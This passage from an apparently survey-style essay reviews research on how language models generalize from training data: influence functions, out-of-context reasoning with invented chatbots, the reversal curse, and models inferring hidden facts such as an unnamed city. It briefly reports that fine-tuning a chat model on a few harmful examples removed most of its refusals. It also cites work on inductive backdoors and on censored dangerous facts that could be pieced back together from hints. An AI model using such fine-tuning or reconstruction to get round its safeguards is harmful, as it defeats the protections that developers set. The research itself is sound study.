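In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) measured generality without reading the texts. They scored the influence of 5 million documents on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, that had the same pretraining data. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones, which covered simple arithmetic, the slope between two points, and linear equations.

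If a model has learned a general method for finding slopes, a document that helps with one slope question should help with others, even if the numbers differ. Ruis and colleagues largely found this pattern: documents' influence scores correlated strongly between many questions of the same mathematical type, but mostly didn't between factual questions. Shared wording could have caused this, so they repeated the experiment with questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and most of the correlation disappeared. Some of the original correlation still seemed to come from how the models formatted their steps.

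The correlations were strongest for slope questions in the larger model. Documents that show how to calculate a slope reached the top 100 for all 20 slope questions in that model and for 16 of the 20 in the 7-billion-parameter model. This fits the trend that Grosse and colleagues reported, but the support is modest because the comparison covers only two models and one type of problem, and the smaller model already did well.

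Ruis and colleagues also searched the top 500 documents for the answers. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The drop from 55% to 30% shouldn't count as evidence of abstraction, because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure.

Ruis and colleagues scanned only 2.5 billion tokens, so the models may depend on rare documents that the sample missed. The researchers think this is unlikely because the sample contained answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents didn't rank highly for influence.

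Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues overcame two of the earlier limits in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They searched all 365 million passages in the pretraining corpus of a model with 8 billion parameters, and their scores covered every weight except the token embeddings. To study the effect of size, they used models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to rank the same 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for each of 5,415 facts. The top sentences stated the fact more often when the model was larger or had trained for longer.

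The larger model's greater reliance on direct statements is consistent with growing abstraction, because a sentence that states a fact matches the query in meaning, unlike one that only mentions the same name. But as with the inflation query, the direct statements also share the query's words, so word overlap could also explain the result.

Chang and colleagues also tested the scores by actually training the model. They took one further training step on a retrieved sentence and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average increases were:

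| How the sentences were chosen | Increase |
|---|---|
| By influence score | 0.90% |
| Known to state the fact | 0.52% |
| By a standard word search | 0.41% |

Influence scores thus have some predictive value for real training, at least over one step. The results also show that the sentences with the most effect are often not the ones a person would pick. When Chang and colleagues used the largest of the three models to search the full corpus for the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was a surface match about a professor in California also called Alemayehu.

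These findings also suggest why *Small-to-Large Generalization* need not conflict with the idea that larger models generalize more abstractly. More biographies in the data could help both small and large models, with small models relying on associations between names and places and large models on stated facts.

### Tracing fine-tuning examples

Influence functions can also rank fine-tuning examples, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they largely do not work on these models. In one experiment, they used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on 20 harmful examples and a varying number of harmless ones. Harmful test requests succeeded 0.24% of the time before fine-tuning, 0.48% after fine-tuning on harmless examples alone, and 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixed set. The harmful examples were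 clearly responsible for the increase, so a good method should rank them as the most influential examples for a harmful reply.

The table shows how often the top-ranked example was in fact harmful.

| Method | Half the set harmful | 8% of the set harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient overlap | 95.0% | 0.1% |
| LiSSA | 95.0% | 0.3% |
| DataInf | 92.5% | 7.3% |
| Similarity of internal representations | 97.5% | 97.7% |

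None of the three influence methods beat chance, which was 8% because 8% of the examples were harmful. They did somewhat better on a Mistral model of similar size, where they were right between 10% and 21% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results to errors in the curvature approximation, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the more basic problem that a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behavior.

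Ruis and colleagues got a better result with EK-FAC, which was not among the methods in this comparison. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning and reading tasks, removed the examples with the highest influence, and trained again. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random or by gradient similarity. LiSSA's results in the table are almost identical to those for raw overlap, which suggests that its curvature correction did very little there. This may explain the disagreement, in which case the problem lies with particular estimates and settings rather than with influence functions in general. Even so, evidence from one setup doesn't automatically carry over to another.

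Neither experiment shows what kind of similarity fine-tuning relies on. For a request about insider trading, the similarity method picked an example about stealing someone's identity. Both are about crime, but both also begin by asking for step-by-step instructions, so either similarity could explain the choice. All of these models have about 7 billion parameters, so the experiments also can't show whether the answer changes with size.

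### Measuring the effect of fine-tuning directly

Matelsky and colleagues avoided approximations. They fine-tuned Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on single short texts about invented entities and measured how the loss on other texts changed. They call this change the empirical influence function.

The model learned the wording of its training text much more than the meaning. After training on "an A is a B" and "every B has a C", with invented names in place of the letters, it was hardly more likely to produce "an A has a C". After training on a chain of causes from A to Z, it was no more likely to say that A causes Z than that Z causes A. It did much better when the same information was in the prompt, although token order still affected its answers too much when it had to say which category contains which.

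This is the most direct evidence here against the idea that fine-tuning works through concepts, but it comes from an extreme case. A single sentence gives training little basis for separating an idea from its wording, and an invented name isn't connected to anything the model learned before. Matelsky and colleagues suggest that larger fine-tuning sets help make up for the weakness. Several of the tests also require the model to combine facts, which is harder than recognizing the same theme in different words. The study tested only one language model, so it can't show a trend with model size.

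An informal experiment compared two older OpenAI models, Babbage and the larger Davinci, on eight tasks, five mathematical and three multiple-choice. It trained each model on 200 examples of one task and then 10 of another, and compared the result with a model trained only on the 10. Training on the first task helped Babbage more than Davinci, which would suggest that transfer grows more slowly with size than other abilities do.

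There are two simpler explanations. Davinci may already have been good at many of the tasks, which leaves less room for improvement. Larger models also tend to learn more from a few examples, so the 10 examples alone may have been nearly enough. The tasks also don't separate wording from meaning. Addition and subtraction problems, for instance, share digits and layout as well as mathematical structure, so either similarity could explain any gain on one from training on the other.

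## Can a model act on a fact it was only told during training?

Matelsky and colleagues trained a model on single sentences, and it learned the wording far better than the meaning. But they mostly tested whether the model would state related facts, and a fact can also change what a model does. Suppose a training text states that a certain chatbot answers in German, and the model later has to reply as that chatbot to a question in English. Shared wording could hardly explain a German reply, as with Grosse and colleagues' translated queries.

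Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran this test on models of different sizes. It requires out-of-context reasoning, which means using information learned in training that is absent from the prompt, without written reasoning steps. In-context learning, by contrast, uses examples in the prompt. (A model may also work out a rule that none of its training texts states, but here the texts state the fact outright.)

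### The Pangolin test

Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, each with one task. Pangolin answers in German, Raccoon gives the antonym of an adjective, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". Of the other three, one gives wrong answers, one picks out a name from the input, and one labels the input's sentiment. The fine-tuning texts described these tasks but contained no examples of the seven chatbots performing them. The test prompt named a chatbot and gave an input such as "What's the weather like?", but didn't mention the chatbot's task. The model then wrote the reply. The score was the average accuracy over the seven chatbots, with 100 inputs for each.

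The models were four versions of GPT-3, with 0.4 billion to 175 billion parameters, and two LLaMA-1 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion. None had previously been trained to follow instructions.

When fine-tuned on 300 identical copies of one description per chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% without fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task. They then had ChatGPT write 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and the score rose to 17%.

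The paper leaves open why paraphrases help. One plausible reason is that a model can fit identical copies of a text by memorizing a single string, whereas across 300 paraphrases only the fact and a few keywords stay the same.

The researchers also added 50 worked examples for each of three other chatbots, whose descriptions were in the training data too. These could teach the model that a description predicts how a chatbot behaves. With paraphrases and worked examples together, the largest model scored 37%. Worked examples without paraphrases did no better than no fine-tuning.

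The score also depended on the format of the test prompt. The largest model scored 37% with one simple prompt, 29% with another, and 19% with a prompt laid out as Python code. Such changes would hardly affect a person who had learned what each chatbot does.

### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Accuracy rose with model size in both model families. It also rose with size when Berglund and colleagues repeated the experiment with a separate set of tasks. The average is slightly misleading because Quokka's task only requires the model to repeat a memorized sentence, so the table gives the GPT-3 scores with and without Quokka. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from rounded scores for individual tasks.

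| GPT-3 parameters | All seven chatbots | Without Quokka |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 10% | 2% |
| 1.3 billion | 14% | 2% |
| 6.7 billion | 29% | 18% |
| 175 billion | 37% | 25% |

When Quokka is excluded, the two smaller models do no better than the untrained baseline, which makes the effect of size look stronger. But the largest model succeeded mainly on antonyms (70%) and calling codes (60%). Every GPT-3 model scored 0% on the Pangolin task with this prompt.

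The small models had nevertheless learned the descriptions. Berglund and colleagues tested recall separately, with 50 prompts that were not in the training set, and looked for keywords in the answers. With enough data, even the smallest model recalled the descriptions as well as the largest.

Recalling the description is easier than acting on it because the answer resembles the training texts. A model that has read 300 sentences linking Pangolin with German only has to produce another one. To act on the description, it has to recall the fact without being asked about it, treat it as an instruction for the current reply, and follow it. No training text shows a German sentence after Pangolin's name, so the model has to connect the word "German" with what it learned about the language in pretraining.

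Part of the gain comes from larger models being better at carrying out the tasks. In a hypothetical example, a small model performs the tasks 20% of the time when the instruction is in the prompt and 10% of the time when it was only in the training data. A large model scores 60% and 30%. The large model's score without the instruction in the prompt is three times the small model's, but both models perform the tasks half as often without it as with it, so the whole gain in this example comes from better skill at the tasks.

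Berglund and colleagues found that their models were more accurate at every size when the instruction was in the prompt than when it appeared only in training, and the gap widened between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The ratio between the two scores followed no consistent pattern. Better task skill therefore explains some of the improvement, but these results don't show how much.

### Joining two facts

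In the experiments so far, the prompt contained the chatbot's name, which also appeared in every relevant training text. In a harder version, one set of texts states that Pangolin answers in German, another states that a company called Latent makes Pangolin, and the prompt mentions only Latent's AI assistant. The texts that describe the task then share no keywords with the prompt.

The best score was 9%, from the LLaMA-1 model with 13 billion parameters, and on most tasks the models scored close to zero. The exception was the German task, where GPT-3 models answered in German for most of the inputs with one prompt format. Berglund and colleagues say only out-of-context reasoning can explain this. It is strange that GPT-3 managed this with two facts after failing the simpler Pangolin test. The prompts were different, though, and a model that had securely learned the fact would have passed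 both tests.

### When examples contradict the description

Nothing in the chatbot training data contradicted the descriptions. In ordinary training data, a statement may conflict with the examples. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested which of the two a model would follow.

In their first experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on short chats in which it refused to give advice about body parts, such as an infected ear, but gave advice about broken objects, such as a chair. They also trained it on plain statements telling it to answer questions about a few body parts that the chats left out.

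Meinke and Evans measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of answering to the probability of refusing. Adding the statements moved the log-odds by 0.58 in the direction the statements called for. They equate this to a rise from a 1% to a 3% chance of answering, though the usual conversion gives a rise to about 1.8%. Either way, the model still nearly always refused. The effect was consistent enough over 20 training runs that chance is an unlikely explanation.

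The second experiment varied model size. The models learned to write short profiles of teachers from examples in which 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. Statements then contradicted this pattern for a country the examples left out, for instance by saying that nearly all teachers in Italy are women. If a model followed the examples, about 20% of the Italian teachers in its profiles would be women, compared with about 90% if it followed the statement.

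The table shows how far the statements moved the log-odds. The last three rows come from versions where the statements and the test share less wording.

| Version | GPT-3 0.4B | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 6.7B | GPT-3 175B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Test names the capital city | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
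| Statements name only cities | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Statements avoid "male" and "female" | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |

Starting from 20%, a shift of 0.52 gives about 30% and a shift of 1.46 gives about 52%. The examples had more influence than the statements in nearly every case. But most of the effects remained statistically significant in the versions with less shared wording, so Meinke and Evans conclude that simple word matching can't explain them.

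They found no clear trend with model size. The largest GPT-3 has over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet its shift in the original version is less than twice as large, and the smaller Llama 2 model shifted more than the larger one. For GPT-3, the shift in the last row does rise steadily with model size, as one would expect if small models depended more on shared words. But the version that names only cities shows no such rise, and the rise in the last row mostly disappeared when the training data also contained accurate statements about countries in the examples.

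This doesn't necessarily contradict the chatbot result. A model of any size can write "Male" or "Female", but larger models are better at antonyms and calling codes. If much of the gain in the chatbot experiment came from task skill, the teacher experiment should show a weaker trend, and it does. The weaker trend could also come from the conflict between the statements and the examples, since larger models may learn more effectively from both.

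### From behavior back to the chatbot

The chatbot test can also run in reverse, with the model identifying Pangolin from German replies. This is a form of abduction, which means inferring the explanation that best fits some observations. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) tested it on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini.

The experiments compared treatment models, fine-tuned on 300 questions and answers about each of three chatbots, with control models that had no such training. The chatbots were Pangolin, Albatross (which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and Axolotl (which uses words that begin with vowels). In the first experiment, the prompt contained replies in one chatbot's style, presented as the model's own, followed by questions about the model's name and behavior.

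The treatment version of GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies. It did so 49% of the time with no replies in the prompt, so the evidence is the increase of at least 35 percentage points. The test failed for Albatross and Axolotl, and replies full of vowels made GPT-4o less likely to call itself Axolotl. GPT-4o mini failed for all three. The treatment models were better at describing the behavior than at naming the chatbot, but they could describe it from the replies in the prompt without remembering the descriptions from training.

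The second experiment is more directly relevant to how fine-tuning generalizes. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned the treatment and control models in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words beginning with vowels, from 30–40% in the first round to over 90% in the last. These replies never mentioned Axolotl. The treatment version of GPT-4o reached 50% after four rounds, while the control version needed all seven. For GPT-4o mini, the descriptions made no significant difference.

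So a model that has read a description of a behavior can learn more from later examples of it. Imran and colleagues looked for signs that the model had identified the behavior as that of the chatbot Axolotl. The model called itself Axolotl more often in the early rounds, but the rate declined after the second round and was below its starting level by the sixth. They suggest that the model may have forgotten the earlier training. Some of the difference between the treatment and control models may also come from the format of that training rather than its content, because the questions and answers made the treatment models' replies shorter and no control model had comparable training on unrelated chatbots.

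Imran and colleagues attribute the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to size, but one pair of models with one successful chatbot is thin evidence for that. They also propose two mechanisms for the successes. The model may take two internal steps, from the replies to a description and from the description to a name. Or training may have given the name and the description similar internal representations, so that anything that activates one also activates the other. Only the first would let a model work out which chatbot could *not* have written the replies, a question the experiments didn't include. (A third idea, from work on other tasks, is that fine-tuning acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations.)

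### The reversal curse

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found a much simpler failure to use a fact, in which a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A". Grosse and colleagues' influence scores for the invented president Zorald Pfaff had suggested the same asymmetry, and this study confirmed it by training models.

The training texts described fictitious celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact was written in 30 paraphrases, which always put the name first for some facts and last for others. The table shows how often the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 answered new questions correctly.

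| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher a probability than a random name from the training set. This held for every GPT-3 size tested, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model also scored near zero on reversed questions. More data didn't help, and neither did adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders. But models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so they are able to make the inference.

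The reversal curse may also help explain why paraphrases helped in the chatbot experiment. "Want German? Talk to Pangolin" puts the language before the name, and a set of 300 paraphrases probably covers both orders for most chatbots. But covering both orders can't be the only reason, since the celebrity paraphrases kept their order and still let the model answer new questions in that order.

Berglund and colleagues looked for the same pattern in facts from pretraining. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order of the two names appeared in GPT-4's training data.

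A fair test needs carefully chosen questions because some facts can't be reversed. For example, "dogs are mammals" doesn't imply "mammals are dogs". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the curse using the correct inverse relation, such as "is the son of" for "is the mother of" when the child is a son. A model that simply swapped the two terms in every sentence would generalize further, but it would also accept false statements such as "mammals are dogs".

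### Reversal in models from 2025 and 2026

The reversal curse persists in newer models, though it is less absolute than the first results suggested. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the same celebrity data and had it choose between the right name and three wrong ones. Guessing would give 25%, but the model scored close to 0% because it always chose names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the description. When the model was instead given the whole training set in its prompt, without fine-tuning, it was right nearly every time.

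Fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories, with invented words in place of the real ones so that pretraining couldn't supply the answers. After fine-tuning on this hierarchy, the model scored above chance on reversed facts. The researchers suggest that the model reached these answers indirectly. For example, if the training texts state that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact supports "eagles are birds" without any reversal of the first.

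Written reasoning helps too. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts and then trained it to reason at length before answering. It scored well above chance on questions that required reversing a fact, including facts that the reasoning training had not covered. The model guessed a name, recalled that name's description in the order it had learned, and checked whether the description matched the question. It had not learned to reverse the facts directly. The checks were unreliable, and accuracy stayed well below what the model achieved with the facts in the prompt. This isn't strictly out-of-context reasoning, because the model writes the fact down before using it.

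*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, recall facts from pretraining, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper counted a fact as stored if the model could complete it, or answer a question about it, after reading the passage that led up to it. By this measure the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they couldn't reliably recall 25–33% of them without written reasoning. Reverse-order questions were harder than direct ones, and written reasoning helped most with reverse-order questions and obscure facts.

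However, reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the model has the fact but fails to retrieve it. Multiple choice also puts the right name in the prompt, which may let the model start from each name and recall what it learned about it, in the original order. This would be the same check that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote out in words, and it wouldn't require the model to store a reversed version of the fact.

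Changing the training data has done more to weaken the reversal curse than adding parameters. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the fine-tuning data for a model with only 1 billion parameters. It then answered 50% of reversed questions, compared with nearly none when fine-tuned on the original facts alone. In controlled experiments, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traces the failure to word order rather than a poor understanding of inverse relations, and finds that training on both orders largely removes it. According to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), the proposed remedies all aim to expose models to facts in both directions.

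Larger models are better at acting on a description they were trained on, but at the sizes tested in 2023 they were no better at reversing stated facts. The better results since then rely on other facts, written reasoning or altered training data, and none isolates the effect of size.

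## Can a model name a rule that no single training example states?

The training texts in the Pangolin experiments stated each fact outright, and the experiments tested whether the model would act on it. A harder case is a fact that no single training text states but that many together imply. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on such texts and then asked them for the unstated fact. They call the ability to infer such facts inductive out-of-context reasoning.

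Their definition starts from a hidden fact z, such as the identity of an unnamed city. Each training document reveals only a little about z. The test questions also depend on z, but they differ in form from all the training documents, and the prompt contains none of those documents. To do well, a model must have learned z during training. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) adds that the model can describe the hidden structure in words.

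The researchers worried that a developer might censor every explicit mention of a dangerous fact in the training data and still leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it. The design is also suited to testing whether models generalize from meaning rather than wording, because the training documents and test questions share little except an arbitrary label.

### Finding City 50337

The city task has four steps:

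1. The researchers chose Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and replaced each name with a label such as "City 50337".
2. They paired each label with 500 real cities at least 2,000 km away, and wrote questions about the distance and the compass direction in five phrasings each. That makes 5,000 examples per label. Comparisons among the five labels added 45 more, for a total of 25,225.
3. They added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result, so that it wouldn't simply match a figure the model had memorized in pretraining.
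4. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on one pass through these examples, and repeated this ten times with new labels. Then they asked the models about the city's name, its country and its food.

A single distance can't identify a city. The table's first row gives three training examples from Treutlein and colleagues' paper, and the other rows give approximate distances along the Earth's surface.

| Place | To Istanbul | To Seoul | To Lima |
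|---|---|---|---|
| City 50337 | 2,300 km | 9,000 km | 10,200 km |
| Paris | 2,300 km | 9,000 km | 10,300 km |
| Algiers | 2,300 km | 9,900 km | 9,900 km |
| A point in northern Sudan | 2,300 km | 9,000 km | 12,500 km |

The distance to Istanbul puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle that runs close to both Paris and Algiers. The distance to Seoul gives a second circle, which excludes Algiers. The two circles cross near Paris and again in the Sudanese desert, so a third distance, to Lima, is needed to exclude the desert. Because of the random errors, each circle is actually a band several hundred kilometers wide, and three bands only narrow the location to a region, but with 500 cities the errors largely cancel.

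The training rewards only good answers about distance and direction, and doesn't require the model to do this geometry or name the city. Memorizing each pair separately wouldn't help with new cities, yet the models' average error was only 283 km for distant cities that weren't in the training data. Treating the label as another name for Paris would produce such answers, since the pretrained model already has a lot of information about where Paris is.

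The models named the right city 56% of the time when asked which one the label stood for. They also beat the untrained model at picking the city's country from a list that included neighboring countries. When asked about food, they assigned 57% probability to the right dish, compared with 20% for guessing, even though the four alternatives came from nearby countries. The distances in the training data don't mention food, so a model that relied on shared wording could only guess.

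Every training and test prompt helped the model by stating at the start that the numbers encode real cities, so it didn't have to discover what kind of thing was hidden. The researchers also chose famous cities because the model could mistake a less familiar city for a more familiar one. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. This resembles Goodman's entrenchment, except that the model chose the more familiar answer despite evidence against it.

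The models also did worse at predicting distances to places within 2,000 km of the hidden city, including the city itself. A person who had worked out that City 50337 is Paris would say that it is 0 km from Paris. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models had trouble giving distances outside the range they had trained on. If so, the models kept a habit tied to the training format alongside the more abstract knowledge.

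### Coins, functions and parities

The other four tasks hide something more abstract than a place.

| Task | Hidden fact | One training example | One test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | How often a named coin lands heads | The result of one flip | Are 70 or 80 heads in 100 flips more likely? |
| Functions | What a function with a meaningless name does | Input 19 gives output 6 | What is the function's definition? |
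| Mixture of functions | Which two functions produce the data | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Which functions could have produced this? |
| Parity | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | Whether a sum of several variables is odd or even | What is the value of this variable? |

A high score on such questions doesn't prove that a model has learned the hidden fact, because a model that answers "x + 14" to any question about a function will be right whenever the function is x + 14. The untrained model is a poor baseline because it often refuses to answer. For most of the open questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore shuffled the prompts. They kept "x + 14" as the target answer but asked about the other functions, and measured how often the model still gave that answer. A model that gives the same answer for every name scores as well on the shuffled prompts as on the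 real ones. Like a boundary test, this comparison checks that an answer appears for the right name and not for the others.

For the functions task, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 96,000 examples involving 19 functions. Treutlein and colleagues report these averages:

| Test | Score | Shuffled baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write a correct definition in Python | 43% | 3% |
| Choose the right description in words | 74% | 20% |
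| Give an input that produces a stated output | 60% | 11% |

The last row may seem to conflict with the reversal curse, because the training examples only went from input to output. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the two cases differ because nobody can derive an invented celebrity's name from a description, but anyone who knows that a function subtracts 11 can work out the input from the output, and pretraining includes plenty of practice at that. In a separate experiment, the model also learned to define uncommon functions, such as x + 883.

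The results varied greatly between very similar functions. The models defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define x + 5. They often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 instead, which is the right kind of rule with the wrong constant. They also struggled with functions that multiply and then add, such as 3x + 2. Combining two functions was harder still. Even after training on combinations of eight of the functions, the models scored only modestly above the baseline when combining the others.

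In the coins task, one flip reveals almost nothing about a coin's bias. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% accuracy, and each model trained on 1,500 examples per coin. When asked directly, every model preferred 80%, whether the coin's true probability of heads was 70% or 80%. But models trained on the 80% coin preferred that answer more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads over 90% of the time for a coin that landed heads in 80% of the examples.

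A name like "City 50337" gives the model something to associate with what it learns, and also hints that there is something to learn. The mixture task removes this help, as the two functions have no names and no prompt mentions that there are two. The models identified the right pair more often than the baseline, but their scores were poor. In *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues describe a later case without a label, in which training a model on outdated bird names made it behave as if it were the 19th century.

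For parity, GPT-3.5 assigned 80% probability to the right value of a variable, where guessing would give 50%. This task doesn't quite fit the definition, because some training examples do in effect state a variable's value. The researchers drew the four to six variables in each sum with replacement, so the same variable can appear twice and cancel out. In a sum of five, the repeats leave a single variable about 18% of the time, although the model still has to cancel them to get that variable's value.

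### Fine-tuning against examples in the prompt

Treutlein and colleagues also tried in-context learning. They put 10, 100 or 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt, asked the same questions and didn't let the model write out its reasoning. Fine-tuning gave better average results on all five tasks. With the examples in the prompt, the model essentially failed on cities, coins and parity, and going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference.

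For stated facts, the opposite was true: models did better with the information in the prompt than with fine-tuning, both in Berglund and colleagues' chatbot experiments and in Lampinen and colleagues' celebrity experiments. This is probably because a model only has to look up a stated fact, but has to combine many weak observations to infer a hidden one. Fine-tuning can do this gradually over thousands of updates, which isn't possible when the model has to answer immediately.

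Treutlein and colleagues conclude from this comparison that the models probably learned the hidden fact during fine-tuning, rather than memorizing the examples and working it out only when asked. GPT-3.5 couldn't work out the fact with 200 examples in its prompt, so it seems unlikely that it could do so from memory.

The comparison favored fine-tuning over in-context learning. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, and the researchers chose tasks to show what it could do. They also did not try to improve the prompts. In-context learning worked better with GPT-4. On the city task, GPT-4o did better in context than GPT-3.5 but still worse than fine-tuned models. These results don't show how well a model would do if it had the examples in its prompt and time to reason in writing.

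### Using a rule and naming it

In the comments on a post by Treutlein and colleagues, a reader argues that the results are less surprising than they look. A pretrained model can already represent an idea such as "subtract 176" and put it into words. Each fine-tuning step slightly strengthens the link between the function's meaningless name and that idea. Once the link is strong enough, the model can define or invert the function using abilities it already had. On this view, the word "reasoning" somewhat overstates what happens.

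In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) similarly hypothesize that fine-tuning steers the model toward a general concept it already represents. If so, the model would still be generalizing through a concept, arguably in the plainest form, but fine-tuning would be selecting that concept rather than building it.

One of the authors noted in a reply that the models were much more reliable at the training task than at naming the hidden fact, so learning to predict the examples doesn't guarantee that a model can describe the rule. A follow-up check found that, across models and functions, accuracy on inputs outside the training range correlated only weakly (about 0.16) with accuracy at writing the function's definition. If fine-tuning simply connected each name to a clear concept, the correlation should be stronger.

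People can also follow rules that they can't state, such as the grammar of their native language. So a model that fails to define the function x + 5 may still have learned the rule without being able to use it in every task.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Treutlein and colleagues repeated four of the five tasks on GPT-4 with the same training data and settings, and GPT-4 had the higher average score on all four. Some of the improvement could come from GPT-4 learning the training task better, so they also compared how well the models learned it.

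| Task | GPT-3.5 runs | GPT-4 runs | Was GPT-4 better at the training task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 10 | 5 | Yes, the error fell from about 280 km to 180 km |
| Coins | 24 | 8 | No |
| Mixture of functions | 20 | 10 | No |
| Parity | 10 | 5 | No |

The last three rows are more interesting because GPT-4 got more out of training data that both models had learned equally well. GPT-3.5 failed to distinguish biased coins from fair ones, while GPT-4 did this very well. But GPT-4 was no better at stating how biased a coin was, which is the part of the task closest to naming the rule. The researchers could classify all 8 GPT-4 models by their preference for 80%, compared with 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models, but this difference could easily be chance. If two misclassified models fell at random among the 32, both would be GPT-3.5 models more than half the time. Treutlein and colleagues also attribute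 part of GPT-4's advantage on the coin questions to better general reasoning, which is the same problem as with the antonyms and calling codes in the chatbot experiment.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of size. They compare only two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which may differ in architecture and pretraining data, since OpenAI hasn't published either. The fine-tuning method may also have differed, because the fine-tuning ran through OpenAI's own service. The researchers left the functions task, which has the clearest test of naming a rule, out of the comparison because fine-tuning GPT-4 on it cost too much. However, they tuned the settings only on GPT-3.5, which if anything put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. They conclude that the ability may improve with scale, but that they would need more careful experiments to be confident.

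### Comparisons within one model family

The same paper compares model sizes more cleanly, though only for parity. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, ten times each, on 384,000 examples. Both sizes beat the baseline. The larger model was better at using a variable inside other code, such as a condition that decides which of two words to print, but the smaller model was better when asked directly for the variable's value.

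This mixed result makes some sense if fine-tuning selects concepts that a model already has. Larger models would then have an advantage where a smaller model lacks the right concept or represents it poorly. A model with 8 billion parameters can represent zero and one, so parity may be a poor test of whether size affects naming.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs Can Aggregate Scattered Training Patches*, compared sizes within several families of models that take both images and text. They cut pictures into small patches, gave all the patches from the same picture the same made-up code, and fine-tuned the models on them. The test closest to naming City 50337 was whether a model could connect the code with a word for what the picture showed, such as "cat". The smallest models, with 1 or 2 billion parameters, consistently failed. Models with around 10 billion generally did best, and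 larger ones were no better. Zhou and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity and that large ones overfit, learning the particular patches too closely.

There seems to be no published replication from 2025 or 2026 that varies the size of text-only models within one family. Wang and colleagues reran the city and function tasks on only one model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The model showed almost no ability to identify the hidden city or function when they applied LoRA to all its layers. When they applied LoRA to one well-chosen layer, the model did well on functions and identified cities with some success. They think training a single layer probably avoids overfitting. Since the same model can pass or fail depending on how researchers fine-tune it, a study that fine-tuned every size the same way could mistake a poor match between method and model for an effect of size.

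## Can a model describe a trait it was trained to show, and what changed inside it?

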